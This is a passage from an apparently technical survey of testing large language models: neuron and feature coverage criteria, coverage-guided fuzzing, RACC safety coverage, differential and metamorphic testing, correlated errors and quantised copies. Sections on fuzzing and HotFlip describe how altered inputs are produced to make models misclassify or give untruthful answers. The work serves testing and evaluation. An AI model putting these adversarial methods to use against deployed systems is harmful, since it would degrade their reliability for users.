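The attention layer calculates a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the key of each token it can draw on, which gives one score per key. It scales the scores, turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these to take a weighted sum of the value vectors. For example, scaled scores of 1 and 0 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the value vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) combine to (2.92, 1.08). The layer runs several of these calculations, called heads,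 in parallel, then joins their results and multiplies them by one more matrix.

In encoder models such as BERT, each token can attend to the whole text. In decoder models such as Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model generates its output one token at a time. T5 combines an encoder and a decoder.

The feed-forward network has two layers, and the first is usually much wider than the token vectors. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of both layers as neurons, along with the joined outputs of the attention heads and the result of the attention layer's final matrix. They leave out queries, keys and values, which they treat as intermediate steps. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has token vectors of 4,096 numbers and a first feed-forward layer of 11,008 units, so by this definition it has 23,296 neurons in each of its 32 blocks, or about 745,000 in all.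 The largest classifier in the DeepXplore experiments had 94,059 neurons.

Each of these neurons gives a separate output for every token, but most coverage criteria need one number per text. Ren and colleagues take the average over all tokens, much as earlier testers averaged a convolutional filter's outputs over the positions in an image. They argue that this reduces noise and works for every type of Transformer. It also hides brief activity:

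| Outputs on five tokens | Average | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

When a neuron's activations are averaged over the tokens of a 100-token review, a strong activation on a single "not" contributes only a hundredth of its value to the average, although that word may reverse the review's meaning.

Studies measure neuron coverage (NC) at different tokens, so NC at the same threshold can mean different things in different studies. *LeCov* (Xie, Song et al., 2024) counts a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold at any step while the model is writing its answer. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li et al., 2024) uses the last token of the user's request, because in a decoder that token can draw on the entire request.

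### Adversarial texts and harmless noise

To test whether errors raise coverage, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. They made one set of altered copies that kept the model's prediction and another that changed it. In one example, the task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. They added each set separately to the originals and compared the increases in coverage. Both enlarged suites had the same number of texts, unlike the suites compared in the DeepGauge experiments.

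The harmless copies raised coverage by an average of 5.7 percentage points and the adversarial copies by 5.9. These averages exclude NLC and NLC+, whose scores are not percentages. With them included, the difference between the two averages is 0.23 points in the published table, but the paper's text gives 0.28 in one place and 0.32 in others. On any of these figures, the harmless copies raised coverage about 95% as much as the adversarial copies did, without causing any errors.

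Chance doesn't explain all of the remainder, since 16 of the 26 comparisons that Ren and colleagues could test were statistically significant. The clearest difference was for NC at a threshold of 0.75 on decoder models, where adversarial copies added 4.1 points and harmless ones added 1.9. NLC, which a tester would want to rise, fell every time they added adversarial texts, because copies close to the existing texts reduce the variance.

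Boundary and strong activation coverage rose the most, by around 20 points, but the number of texts may explain nearly all of the increase. Ordinary test texts already scored 45% to 50%, whereas the ordinary images in the DeepHunter experiments scored 0.4% or less. The scores could be this high because the neurons' ranges were set from a small sample. If the ranges come from 5,000 training texts and the suite contains 5,000 comparable texts, each neuron's highest output is equally likely to come from either group. The suite would then exceed the training maximum for about half of the neurons, whatever the texts contain.

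Ren and colleagues mention sample sizes of 1,000 and 5,000 without saying which they used to set the ranges, but 5,000 fits their results well. Assuming 5,000, the same reasoning predicts strong activation coverage of 33% for 2,500 texts, 50% for 5,000 and 67% for 10,000. They measured 29% to 41%, 45% to 50%, and 62% to 70%, respectively.

### Variety in a test suite

Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with 5,000 slightly altered copies of a few texts (the paper gives both 100 and 500 as the number of originals) and with a larger set of such copies. They argued that a good criterion should rank the real texts first, the larger set of copies second and the smaller set last.

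The paper reports success in 44 of 56 cases, but its tables contain only 55. In one case marked as a success, NLC+ on T5, the scores are in the wrong order, so the correct count is 43 of 55. The last column below compares only the two suites of equal size.

| Criterion | All three suites in the expected order | Real texts above an equal number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
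| k-multisection | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Boundary | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Causality-aware | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| NLC | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| NLC+ | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The comparison at equal size is fairer, and the real texts scored higher in 52 of its 55 cases. NLC looks poor in the middle column mainly because it often gave the larger set of copies a lower score than the smaller set. This may not be a mistake, since more copies of the same texts add little variety.

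The three failures at equal size were ties caused by saturation. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT had 100% NC on both the real texts and the copies, and at 0.5 it had 99.9% on both. A clear difference appeared only at 0.75, with 83.0% on the real texts and 65.7% on the copies. Llama 2 was far from saturated at 0.5, with 60.3% on the real texts, so a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

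Ren and colleagues also compared 5,000 texts from one class with 5,000 texts split between two classes. The mixed suite had higher coverage in 31 of 33 cases, and the other two were ties on BERT, again at the lower thresholds. As with image classifiers, a tester could learn the same thing by counting the labels. Label counts would not identify near-copies, but a tester could find those by comparing the wording. The experiments do not show whether coverage is better than comparing the wording, which requires no access to the model's activations.

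### Fuzzing with three criteria

Ren and colleagues' fuzzer started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. It kept an altered text for further changes if the text raised coverage without changing the prediction. Ren and colleagues tried NC, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage separately, and then a version that kept texts raising at least one of the three.

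| Guidance | Adversarial texts per 10,000 | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 |
| Boundary | 1,815 | 115 |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

The gain from NC was 15 texts. If every altered text succeeded or failed independently, the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 52, so chance would produce a gap of 15 or more about three times in four. The gain of 226 from boundary coverage is more than four standard deviations, and the gain of 456 from the combination is more than eight.

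Those larger gains are less certain than they look, because texts from the same seed tend to succeed or fail together. Each seed had about ten altered copies on average. In the extreme case where all ten had the same result, the standard deviation would be about three times as large. The boundary result would then be within the range expected by chance, while the combined result would still be fairly unlikely to arise by chance.

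A more serious problem is that the runs may differ in more than guidance. Ren and colleagues describe the baseline as random mutation of the initial dataset, whereas the guided fuzzer can alter a text it has already altered. If the baseline could not do this, the guided runs had an advantage, because several changes to the same text can take it further from the original and make a changed prediction more likely.

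Stacking would also explain the order of the results. NC is nearly saturated on some of these models, so the fuzzer would keep few altered texts and the run would resemble the baseline. Boundary and strong activation coverage have more room to rise, and a rule that accepts an increase in any of the three criteria keeps the most texts. The number of adversarial texts increases in the same order. Ren and colleagues instead attribute the combined gain to the criteria capturing different aspects of the model's behaviour. A baseline that kept altered texts at random, at the same rate as the guided run, would distinguish between the two explanations.

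For translation and summarisation, Ren and colleagues measured the fall in BLEU, a score based on word overlap with a reference text. Random mutation reduced it by 7.1%, NC guidance by 7.6% and the combination by 10.7%. If several stacked changes alter the meaning of the source text, however, a faithful translation should differ from the reference, and the lower score would not indicate a fault.

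In their LeCov experiments, Xie and colleagues included a baseline that decided at random whether to keep each altered question. On open-ended factual questions, it caused the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to give untruthful answers in 60% of tests. Guidance by neurons that were active at any step raised this to 86%. This is better evidence for guidance than Ren and colleagues' comparison, because both the random and guided versions could stack changes.

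The comparison still has weaknesses. Xie and colleagues do not say how many questions the random version kept, so the two versions may have differed in how much stacking they allowed. Their mutations included deleting and swapping random words, which can leave a question without a clear answer. The successful criterion had also already reached 91% to 99.6% coverage on the same model in another experiment with 1,000 tests. With so little coverage left to gain, it probably provided little guidance, unless the threshold or the data made a large difference.

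### Too costly or uninformative?

A criterion can fail on a large model because it takes too much computation or because its score contains too little information. Better hardware solves only the first problem. Neuron coverage (NC) needs only one yes-or-no value per neuron, so memory is not an obstacle even for the largest models, but its score saturates at low thresholds and so contains little information.

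NLC needs much more memory because it keeps a covariance matrix for each layer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the widest layer of each block has 28,672 units, so its covariance matrix has about 822 million entries and takes up 3.3 GB at four bytes per entry. Across the model's 80 blocks, these layers alone need about 263 GB. The arithmetic is less of a problem because, after averaging over tokens, each text adds only one vector per layer. Updating all 80 matrices then takes roughly as many multiplications as running the model on one token.

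The number of items to cover grows even faster for criteria based on combinations of neurons. A single layer of 28,672 units has about 411 million pairs, each with four on–off states, and about 3.9 trillion groups of three. Sign-sign coverage also requires comparing pairs of tests, and 5,000 texts form about 12.5 million pairs. It would probably also be uninformative, because it requires both texts to give the same sign for all but one of the 28,672 units, which is very unlikely for two ordinary texts.

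Ren and colleagues excluded top-k coverage partly because of its complexity, but that alone does not justify excluding it. Sorting 28,672 activations takes roughly 420,000 comparisons, while the covariance matrix has about two thousand times as many entries. Zhou and colleagues calculated top-k coverage on models with up to 27 billion parameters and judged it and NC the two most effective criteria.

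Zhou and colleagues excluded k-multisection, boundary and surprise coverage because these require activations from the training data. The hidden states for 8,000 requests took up 5.2 terabytes, and the researchers estimate that those requests amounted to 0.0002% of the training data. To find each neuron's range, a tester needs to store only its running minimum and maximum, but somebody would still have to run the model over its entire training text, which developers often do not publish. A smaller sample makes the calculation practical, but boundary scores may then mostly reflect the number of tests.

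Run times also vary widely. Zhou and colleagues report that causality-aware coverage takes hundreds of times longer than NC, and Ren and colleagues calculated it on only three layers. For text generation, Ren and colleagues' fuzzing runs took about 36 minutes with NC and more than two hours with three criteria. They call these times practical but give none for random mutation, so it is unknown how much time guidance adds.

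In the classification runs, the combination found 7.7 adversarial texts per second and NC found 16.5, if the published times cover the whole run. Random mutation needs no coverage calculation, so it was probably at least as fast as the NC run. In a fixed amount of time, a tester might therefore find more adversarial texts without any guidance.

Ren and colleagues consider the criteria equally useful across model sizes because BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama 2 (7 billion) had similar success rates in the experiments on variety. This is encouraging, but the three models also differ in design, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. The experiments also did not cover the much larger models in use in 2026. For those, Ren and colleagues recommend looking for small, representative parts of the network to measure, because averaging every internal output takes more computation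 as the model grows.

### Ordinary and harmful requests

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues measured how coverage changes when a test suite includes harmful requests as well as ordinary ones. They started with 1,500 ordinary requests and added either 500 paraphrases or 500 plainly harmful requests, of the kind that safety-trained models refuse. In another version, they replaced 500 of the ordinary requests with harmful ones. The table gives the relative change in NC in the attention layers.

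| Model | 500 paraphrases added | 500 harmful requests added | 500 ordinary requests replaced by harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | +1.9% | +3.6% | −0.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | +3.2% | +10.4% | +4.0% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | +4.8% | +7.5% | −1.1% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | +2.7% | +3.4% | −3.1% |

On all four models, harmful requests added more coverage than paraphrases. That could be because the paraphrases repeated earlier requests while the harmful ones covered new subjects. The last column shows the results of replacing ordinary requests with harmful ones, which keeps the suite the same size. Coverage rose on Llama 2 but fell on the other three models, so harmful requests usually contributed no more than the ordinary ones they replaced.

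The activations contain more information than these scores suggest. Zhou and colleagues grouped Llama 2's activations automatically and found that, in the last block, ordinary requests were grouped with their paraphrases and apart from requests the model refuses. They used 200 requests of each kind. NC discards most of this structure. Its threshold also had to vary between models, from 0.1 for OPT to 50 for Gemma 2.

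In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to retain the part of the activations that matters for safety. They ran each model on a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and used principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. RACC measures how far a new prompt's activations extend along each direction. The simplest of its six criteria is the share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly, which is neuron coverage with directions in place of neurons. Others count pairs of directions that are active together, or groups of similar prompts that the test suite reaches.

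The criteria were tested on three 7-billion-parameter models. The figures below are average relative changes in coverage for one collection of harmful prompts, across RACC's six criteria and five neuron-level criteria.

| Added to the suite | Neuron-level criteria | RACC |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +8.7% | +5.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +21.6% | +0.8% |

On a second collection, harmless prompts raised the neuron-level average by 43.3%. NC barely changed because it started between 99% and 100%, so the increase came from the other four criteria. RACC is less sensitive to prompts that are irrelevant to a safety test, and it uses only 64 numbers per layer.

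The neuron-level scores can still be informative for other purposes. Harmless prompts on new subjects add variety, which a tester of general ability would want to count. RACC depends heavily on its calibration set. It may miss a kind of harm unlike anything in the 100 prompts, and with so few prompts, some of the 64 directions may reflect accidents of the sample.

### Coverage of learned features

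Another approach measures coverage over features learned by another network instead of over neurons. A sparse autoencoder encodes a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from as few active features as possible. Many of the features respond to something a person can describe, which is less often true of single neurons.

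*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines Feature Activation Coverage as the share of the task-relevant features activated by a large reference collection that a dataset also activates. A language model picks out the relevant features, and each feature's activation is measured by its maximum over the tokens instead of its average. If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and a dataset activates 150 of them, the dataset's coverage is 75%.

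Their system then tries to generate text that activates the missing features. For each feature, it prompts a language model to write examples from the feature's description, and picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. It then prompts the language model with this pair to generate more examples, and keeps those that activate the feature. This is more directed than fuzzing with NC, because an uncovered neuron usually has no description of the text that would activate it.

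Li and colleagues used the method to create training data rather than to find faults. Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with performance after training, and 2,000 of their examples gave results comparable to 300,000 from an earlier method. This supports using learned features to measure relevant variety, but the experiments did not test whether those features would lead a fuzzer to more errors.

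Coverage of learned features can also saturate. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) reports that roughly 8,000 to 16,000 prompts activated more than 99% of the features at least once in each of several autoencoders for a model's first layer. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, possibly because some features there are very rare or never activate.

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) applies a graded version of coverage to existing benchmarks. It compares how strongly a benchmark activates each feature with the benchmark's average, and labels a feature missing if its score over a set of benchmarks is below about 0.7% of that average. The resulting list of neglected subjects is more useful to someone writing new tests than a single percentage.

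Two criteria from July 2026 measure coverage of material outside the model. For systems that look up passages before answering, *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) uses the retrieved passages as its units of coverage. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) checks whether a test suite covers each requirement in a written prompt. It measures how uncertain a language model is about a test, then emphasises one requirement and measures again. If the uncertainty falls by enough, the test counts as covering that requirement. A developer can act on a gap in either score by writing a test for the unused passage or the uncovered requirement, without working out what an inactive neuron represents.

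## Searching for disagreements between large language models

Testers can drop coverage from DeepXplore's objective and search only for disagreements between networks. This requires an input that can change in small steps, the same input for every network, access to the weights, outputs that are easy to compare, and networks that make different mistakes. Image classifiers mostly meet these conditions, but all of them are hard to meet with large language models from different developers.

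### From pixels to words

Gradient-based testing can make a pixel slightly brighter and still produce an image, but it can't change a word slightly. For discrete inputs, Pei and colleagues rounded the gradient to whole numbers, which works for a feature that is either 0 or 1, such as a permission in an Android app. Rounding doesn't work for tokens, because a token's number is only its place in a list, and tokens 500 and 501 may be unrelated.

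A language model first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding, and a tester can calculate a gradient with respect to these vectors. But only the vectors in the model's embedding table correspond to tokens. If "good" is (1, 0) and "fine" is (0.4, 0.8), a small gradient step from "good" might lead to (0.9, 0.1), which is not the vector of any token.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient differently, to estimate what each possible replacement would do to a text classifier. In terms of embeddings, the estimate is:

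estimated change = g · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and g is the gradient at e_old of the quantity the search is meant to increase. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every replacement at every position. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are five million replacements, far too many to try one by one.

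The estimate is a straight-line forecast, so it is reliable only for nearby tokens. Suppose the search is trying to increase z − z², where z is a token's position along one direction and the old token is at 0. The slope there is 1. For a token at 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 and the true change is 0.16. For a token at 3, the estimate is 3 but the true change is −6, so the token with the higher estimate is the worse replacement. An image search can avoid this problem by taking small steps, but a text search has to run the model on its most promising candidates to see which work.

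HotFlip caused a character-level news classifier to mislabel more than 90% of the articles with at least 90% confidence. Its changes to the text rarely altered the meaning, since people's accuracy at labelling the articles fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Changing whole words was much harder. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the right label changes too. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, among other limits. Changing one or two words under these limits produced only 41 misclassified reviews, 2% of those the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Differential testing could relax the limits, because the right label can change as long as it is still clear. It would still need a check that the new text makes sense.

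### Separate vocabularies and closed weights

DeepXplore adds up the gradients of several networks, pixel by pixel. Language models from different developers usually have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokeniser might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and another into "unhelp" and "ful". The first model's gradient then describes replacements for "un" and the second's describes replacements for "unhelp", each from a different vocabulary, so the two gradients can't be added entry by entry. A tester could turn each candidate back into text and run both models on it, but this gives up the quick estimate that made the gradient useful.

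Two copies of one model avoid the problem because they share a tokeniser. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) that gradient search finds inputs on which copies of the same open model at two numerical precisions disagree, while random mutation rarely does.

A crosscoder is a network that learns one set of features to describe the activations of two models, which partly provides a shared space for them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies this method to models with different architectures. But the features describe the models' internal activity, so they don't directly give a tester new text to try.

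All these methods also need the model's weights. The developers of the strongest models in 2026 keep the weights private and offer access through an interface that returns text and, at most, some token probabilities. A tester can run such a model on any input but cannot compute its gradients.

### What counts as a disagreement

Written answers are harder to compare than image labels because two answers can agree in different words, as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" do. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) reports that when six models had to keep their answers short, in 51.9% of cases the short answer was correct but no longer matched what the same model had written without the limit. A tester who compared the texts would have counted these correct answers as disagreements.

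Researchers often avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) did so because methods for judging free text precisely were still developing. Multiple-choice results are easier to trust, but they leave out most of what people use chatbots for.

Language models also usually pick each token partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose model A answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and model B answers "yes" 40% of the time. If each answers once, they disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. But two answers from A differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and two from B differ with probability 0.48. The average of these is 0.45, so only 0.09 of the 0.54 comes from a difference between the models. This excess always equals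 the square of the gap between the models' "yes" rates, here 0.3².

To measure that gap, the tester has to ask each model the question repeatedly. With 20 answers from each model, the standard error of the gap is √(0.21/20 + 0.24/20) = 0.15, so a true gap of 0.3 is only two standard errors. If the tester screens 1,000 questions and keeps every gap of two standard errors or more, around 50 questions on which the models do not differ will pass by chance. The tester therefore has to retest the questions that pass, using new answers.

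Always choosing the most likely token removes sampling randomness, but a little variation can remain because rounding errors can depend on which inputs the computer processes together. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models that choose between options, therefore includes reruns of the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders. Any answers that change in these reruns give a noise floor for judging the effect of compression.

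### Mistakes that models share

Even a perfect comparison of two models misses the errors they share. Pei and colleagues considered this limitation minor, but researchers have since measured shared errors in language models and found them to be common.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered an exam question wrongly.

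| Public leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same base design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and base design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed.

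Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked as a mistake, which could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy. Tempting options are still a problem for differential testing, because it can't detect an error when two models give the same wrong answer, whatever the cause.

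Goel and colleagues corrected for accuracy with a measure they call CAPA. It compares the observed agreement between two models, c_obs, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. If the models were independent, they would agree on the right option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.65 in total. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA, which measures agreement beyond this baseline, is about 0.28. The paper sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both collections of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much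 of the trend.

Tests on models from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. On one dataset, the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, slightly more than the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of a leading judge and those of an open-weight one was only 0.07. Comparing a strong model with a weaker one might therefore reveal more of the strong model's errors, but many of the disagreements would come from the weaker model's mistakes.

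Adding models helps much less when their errors are correlated. If n models have an average error correlation of r, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

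Sampling noise does not fully explain the errors that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Thirty answers from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent answers.

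Correlations between models are higher in forecasting but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation comes from the events themselves.

Using many models can still help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 leading models. All the models in one group failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but in a group of 52 models, at least one answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions correctly. The science result is weaker than it looks, because each question has four options and at least one of 52 models is likely to be right by luck.

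Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows why choosing more varied models may not help much. Suman Jana had also worked on DeepXplore. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to about 2.5%. The 0.5% baseline depends only on the models' accuracy, so making their errors less correlated doesn't change it.

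One study tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers on each model's activations to read its verdict on each claim. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted differed less, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher across families.

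Gorbett and colleagues also combined differential testing with a metamorphic relation to prove some shared errors without labels. They ask both models about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error even though they never disagreed. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their text output were false. The check proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. It can't detect shared errors where at least one model rejects the true claim.

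### A model and its compressed copy

Comparing a language model with a compressed copy of itself avoids several of these problems. The two share a tokeniser, and the copy should match the original. Ordinary benchmark questions also reveal many differences, so testers can find them without a search.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit models with copies quantised using six schemes. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, two of the schemes flipped 12% to 30% of the answers.

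Flips from wrong to right largely offset flips from right to wrong because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more easily. On a broad exam, one 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the original got 600 of 1,000 questions right, about 30 right answers would become wrong and 53 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 53, about 18, became right, there would be 48 flips in total, but accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points.

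Public results show the same pattern on a larger scale. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed copy on some task. The median share of questions that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the two versions got different questions right.

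Flips also determine how many questions a tester needs to show that two versions are equally accurate. Singh's formula gives roughly 6.18d/m² questions, where d is the share of questions that flip and m is the largest acceptable difference in accuracy. Two 4-bit versions of one 7-billion-parameter model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 questions, with 17.66% of the questions flipping. Showing that they differ by less than 2 points would take about 2,730 questions. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none based on an acceptable difference set in advance.

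Even careful compression changes some tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a copy that uses 5.7 bits per weight. The copy ranked a different next token first at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%, even though it received the original's text at every step. If such changes were independent, only 15% of 100-token answers would contain none. Many changes may affect only the wording, so a tester who compares whole answers faces the free-text problem again.

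A tester can use the probabilities to estimate how many tokens will change. The total variation between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, so a change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.1. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the share of tokens that change is close to the average total variation. An average of 0.02 therefore suggests that about 2% of the model's top choices will differ. The rule holds because compression shifts the models' scores much as random noise would, but it is not mathematically guaranteed.

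These differences only weakly predict which answers are wrong. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether disagreement between an 8-bit model and a lower-precision copy could predict the 8-bit model's errors. They measured predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the best disagreement score reached 0.684, while the model's own uncertainty reached 0.682 without a second run. Asking the same 8-bit model again with the options in a different order scored higher, at 0.732.

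The result makes sense because both signals tend to pick out questions whose top options are nearly tied. Khan and T tested only two small models, and larger ones lose less when compressed. Their noise floor was also high, since going from 16 bits to 8 changed 5.0% of the smaller model's answers but barely changed its accuracy.

### Testing without gradients

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) compare two models using an answer from only one of them. The second model assigns a probability to each token in that answer. The score is the second model's perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a two-token answer gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gets 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, a sign of a possible error.

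This works across tokenisers because the second model tokenises the text itself. It also works when the first model is closed, as long as the tester can read the second model's probabilities. On exam questions, the average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty. The advantage was less consistent on trivia questions, where the first model's perplexity sometimes did better. The second model could also assign a low probability to a correct answer in unusual words.

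Metamorphic testing also works on closed models, since it needs only their text output. The largest study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), implemented 36 relations, such as the rule that a paraphrase should not change the answer, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of the tests, though none of the three was still a leading model by 2026. The same research group describes its tool in *LLMORPH* (2026) and gives an overview in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026).

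When the researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from the measure that compared the meanings of the two answers.

They also repeated the failing tests ten times. Most failures recurred in at least six runs, so they were not just sampling noise. But 23% of false alarms and 21% of real faults recurred in all ten runs, so a stable difference is not necessarily an error.

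Other black-box methods look for changes between versions of a model rather than errors. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a company has altered the model behind its API. The method looks for "border inputs", on which two or more tokens tie for most likely, because even a small change to the model can alter how often each of those tokens appears. It reads only the output tokens and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods. Like DeepXplore, it benefits from inputs near a decision boundary, but it finds them without gradients.

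A tester may also want to know how two models differ in general. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), both models answer 1,000 prompts from real users, and a third model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method groups similar differences and turns each group into a hypothesis about how the models behave, which a tester can then check on a separate set of 500 prompts. The method needs no answer key because it doesn't decide which model is right. However, its results depend on which differences the third model detects.

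### Why gradient search stalled

Gradient search for disagreements between language models from different developers has not become an established way to test them. Models with different vocabularies have no shared input space, so DeepXplore's sum of gradients is undefined for them. Closed models don't give testers access to the weights, which they need to compute gradients. These obstacles can't be the whole explanation, because some open models share a tokeniser. Text is also discrete, which makes the search harder but doesn't prevent it.

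There is also direct evidence that free text makes a poor oracle, since almost four in ten of the metamorphic violations that researchers checked were false alarms. But this problem affects every search method, so it doesn't explain why gradients in particular fell out of use. Shared errors don't explain it either, because they limit what any comparison of models can find. They also leave many disagreements. On Helm, pairs of models chose different answers to 40% of the questions that both got wrong.

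Another plausible explanation is that testers no longer need a search to find disagreements. DeepXplore's two best digit classifiers were right on about 98.6% and 99.0% of ordinary test images, so they could disagree on at most about 2.5% of them. Language models disagree on many ordinary questions, and most of the effort goes into deciding which answer is right. Coverage is also a weak signal, which may have given researchers less reason to adapt DeepXplore. A direct test of whether search is still needed would spend equal effort checking answers from gradient search and from ordinary prompts, then count the confirmed faults from each.
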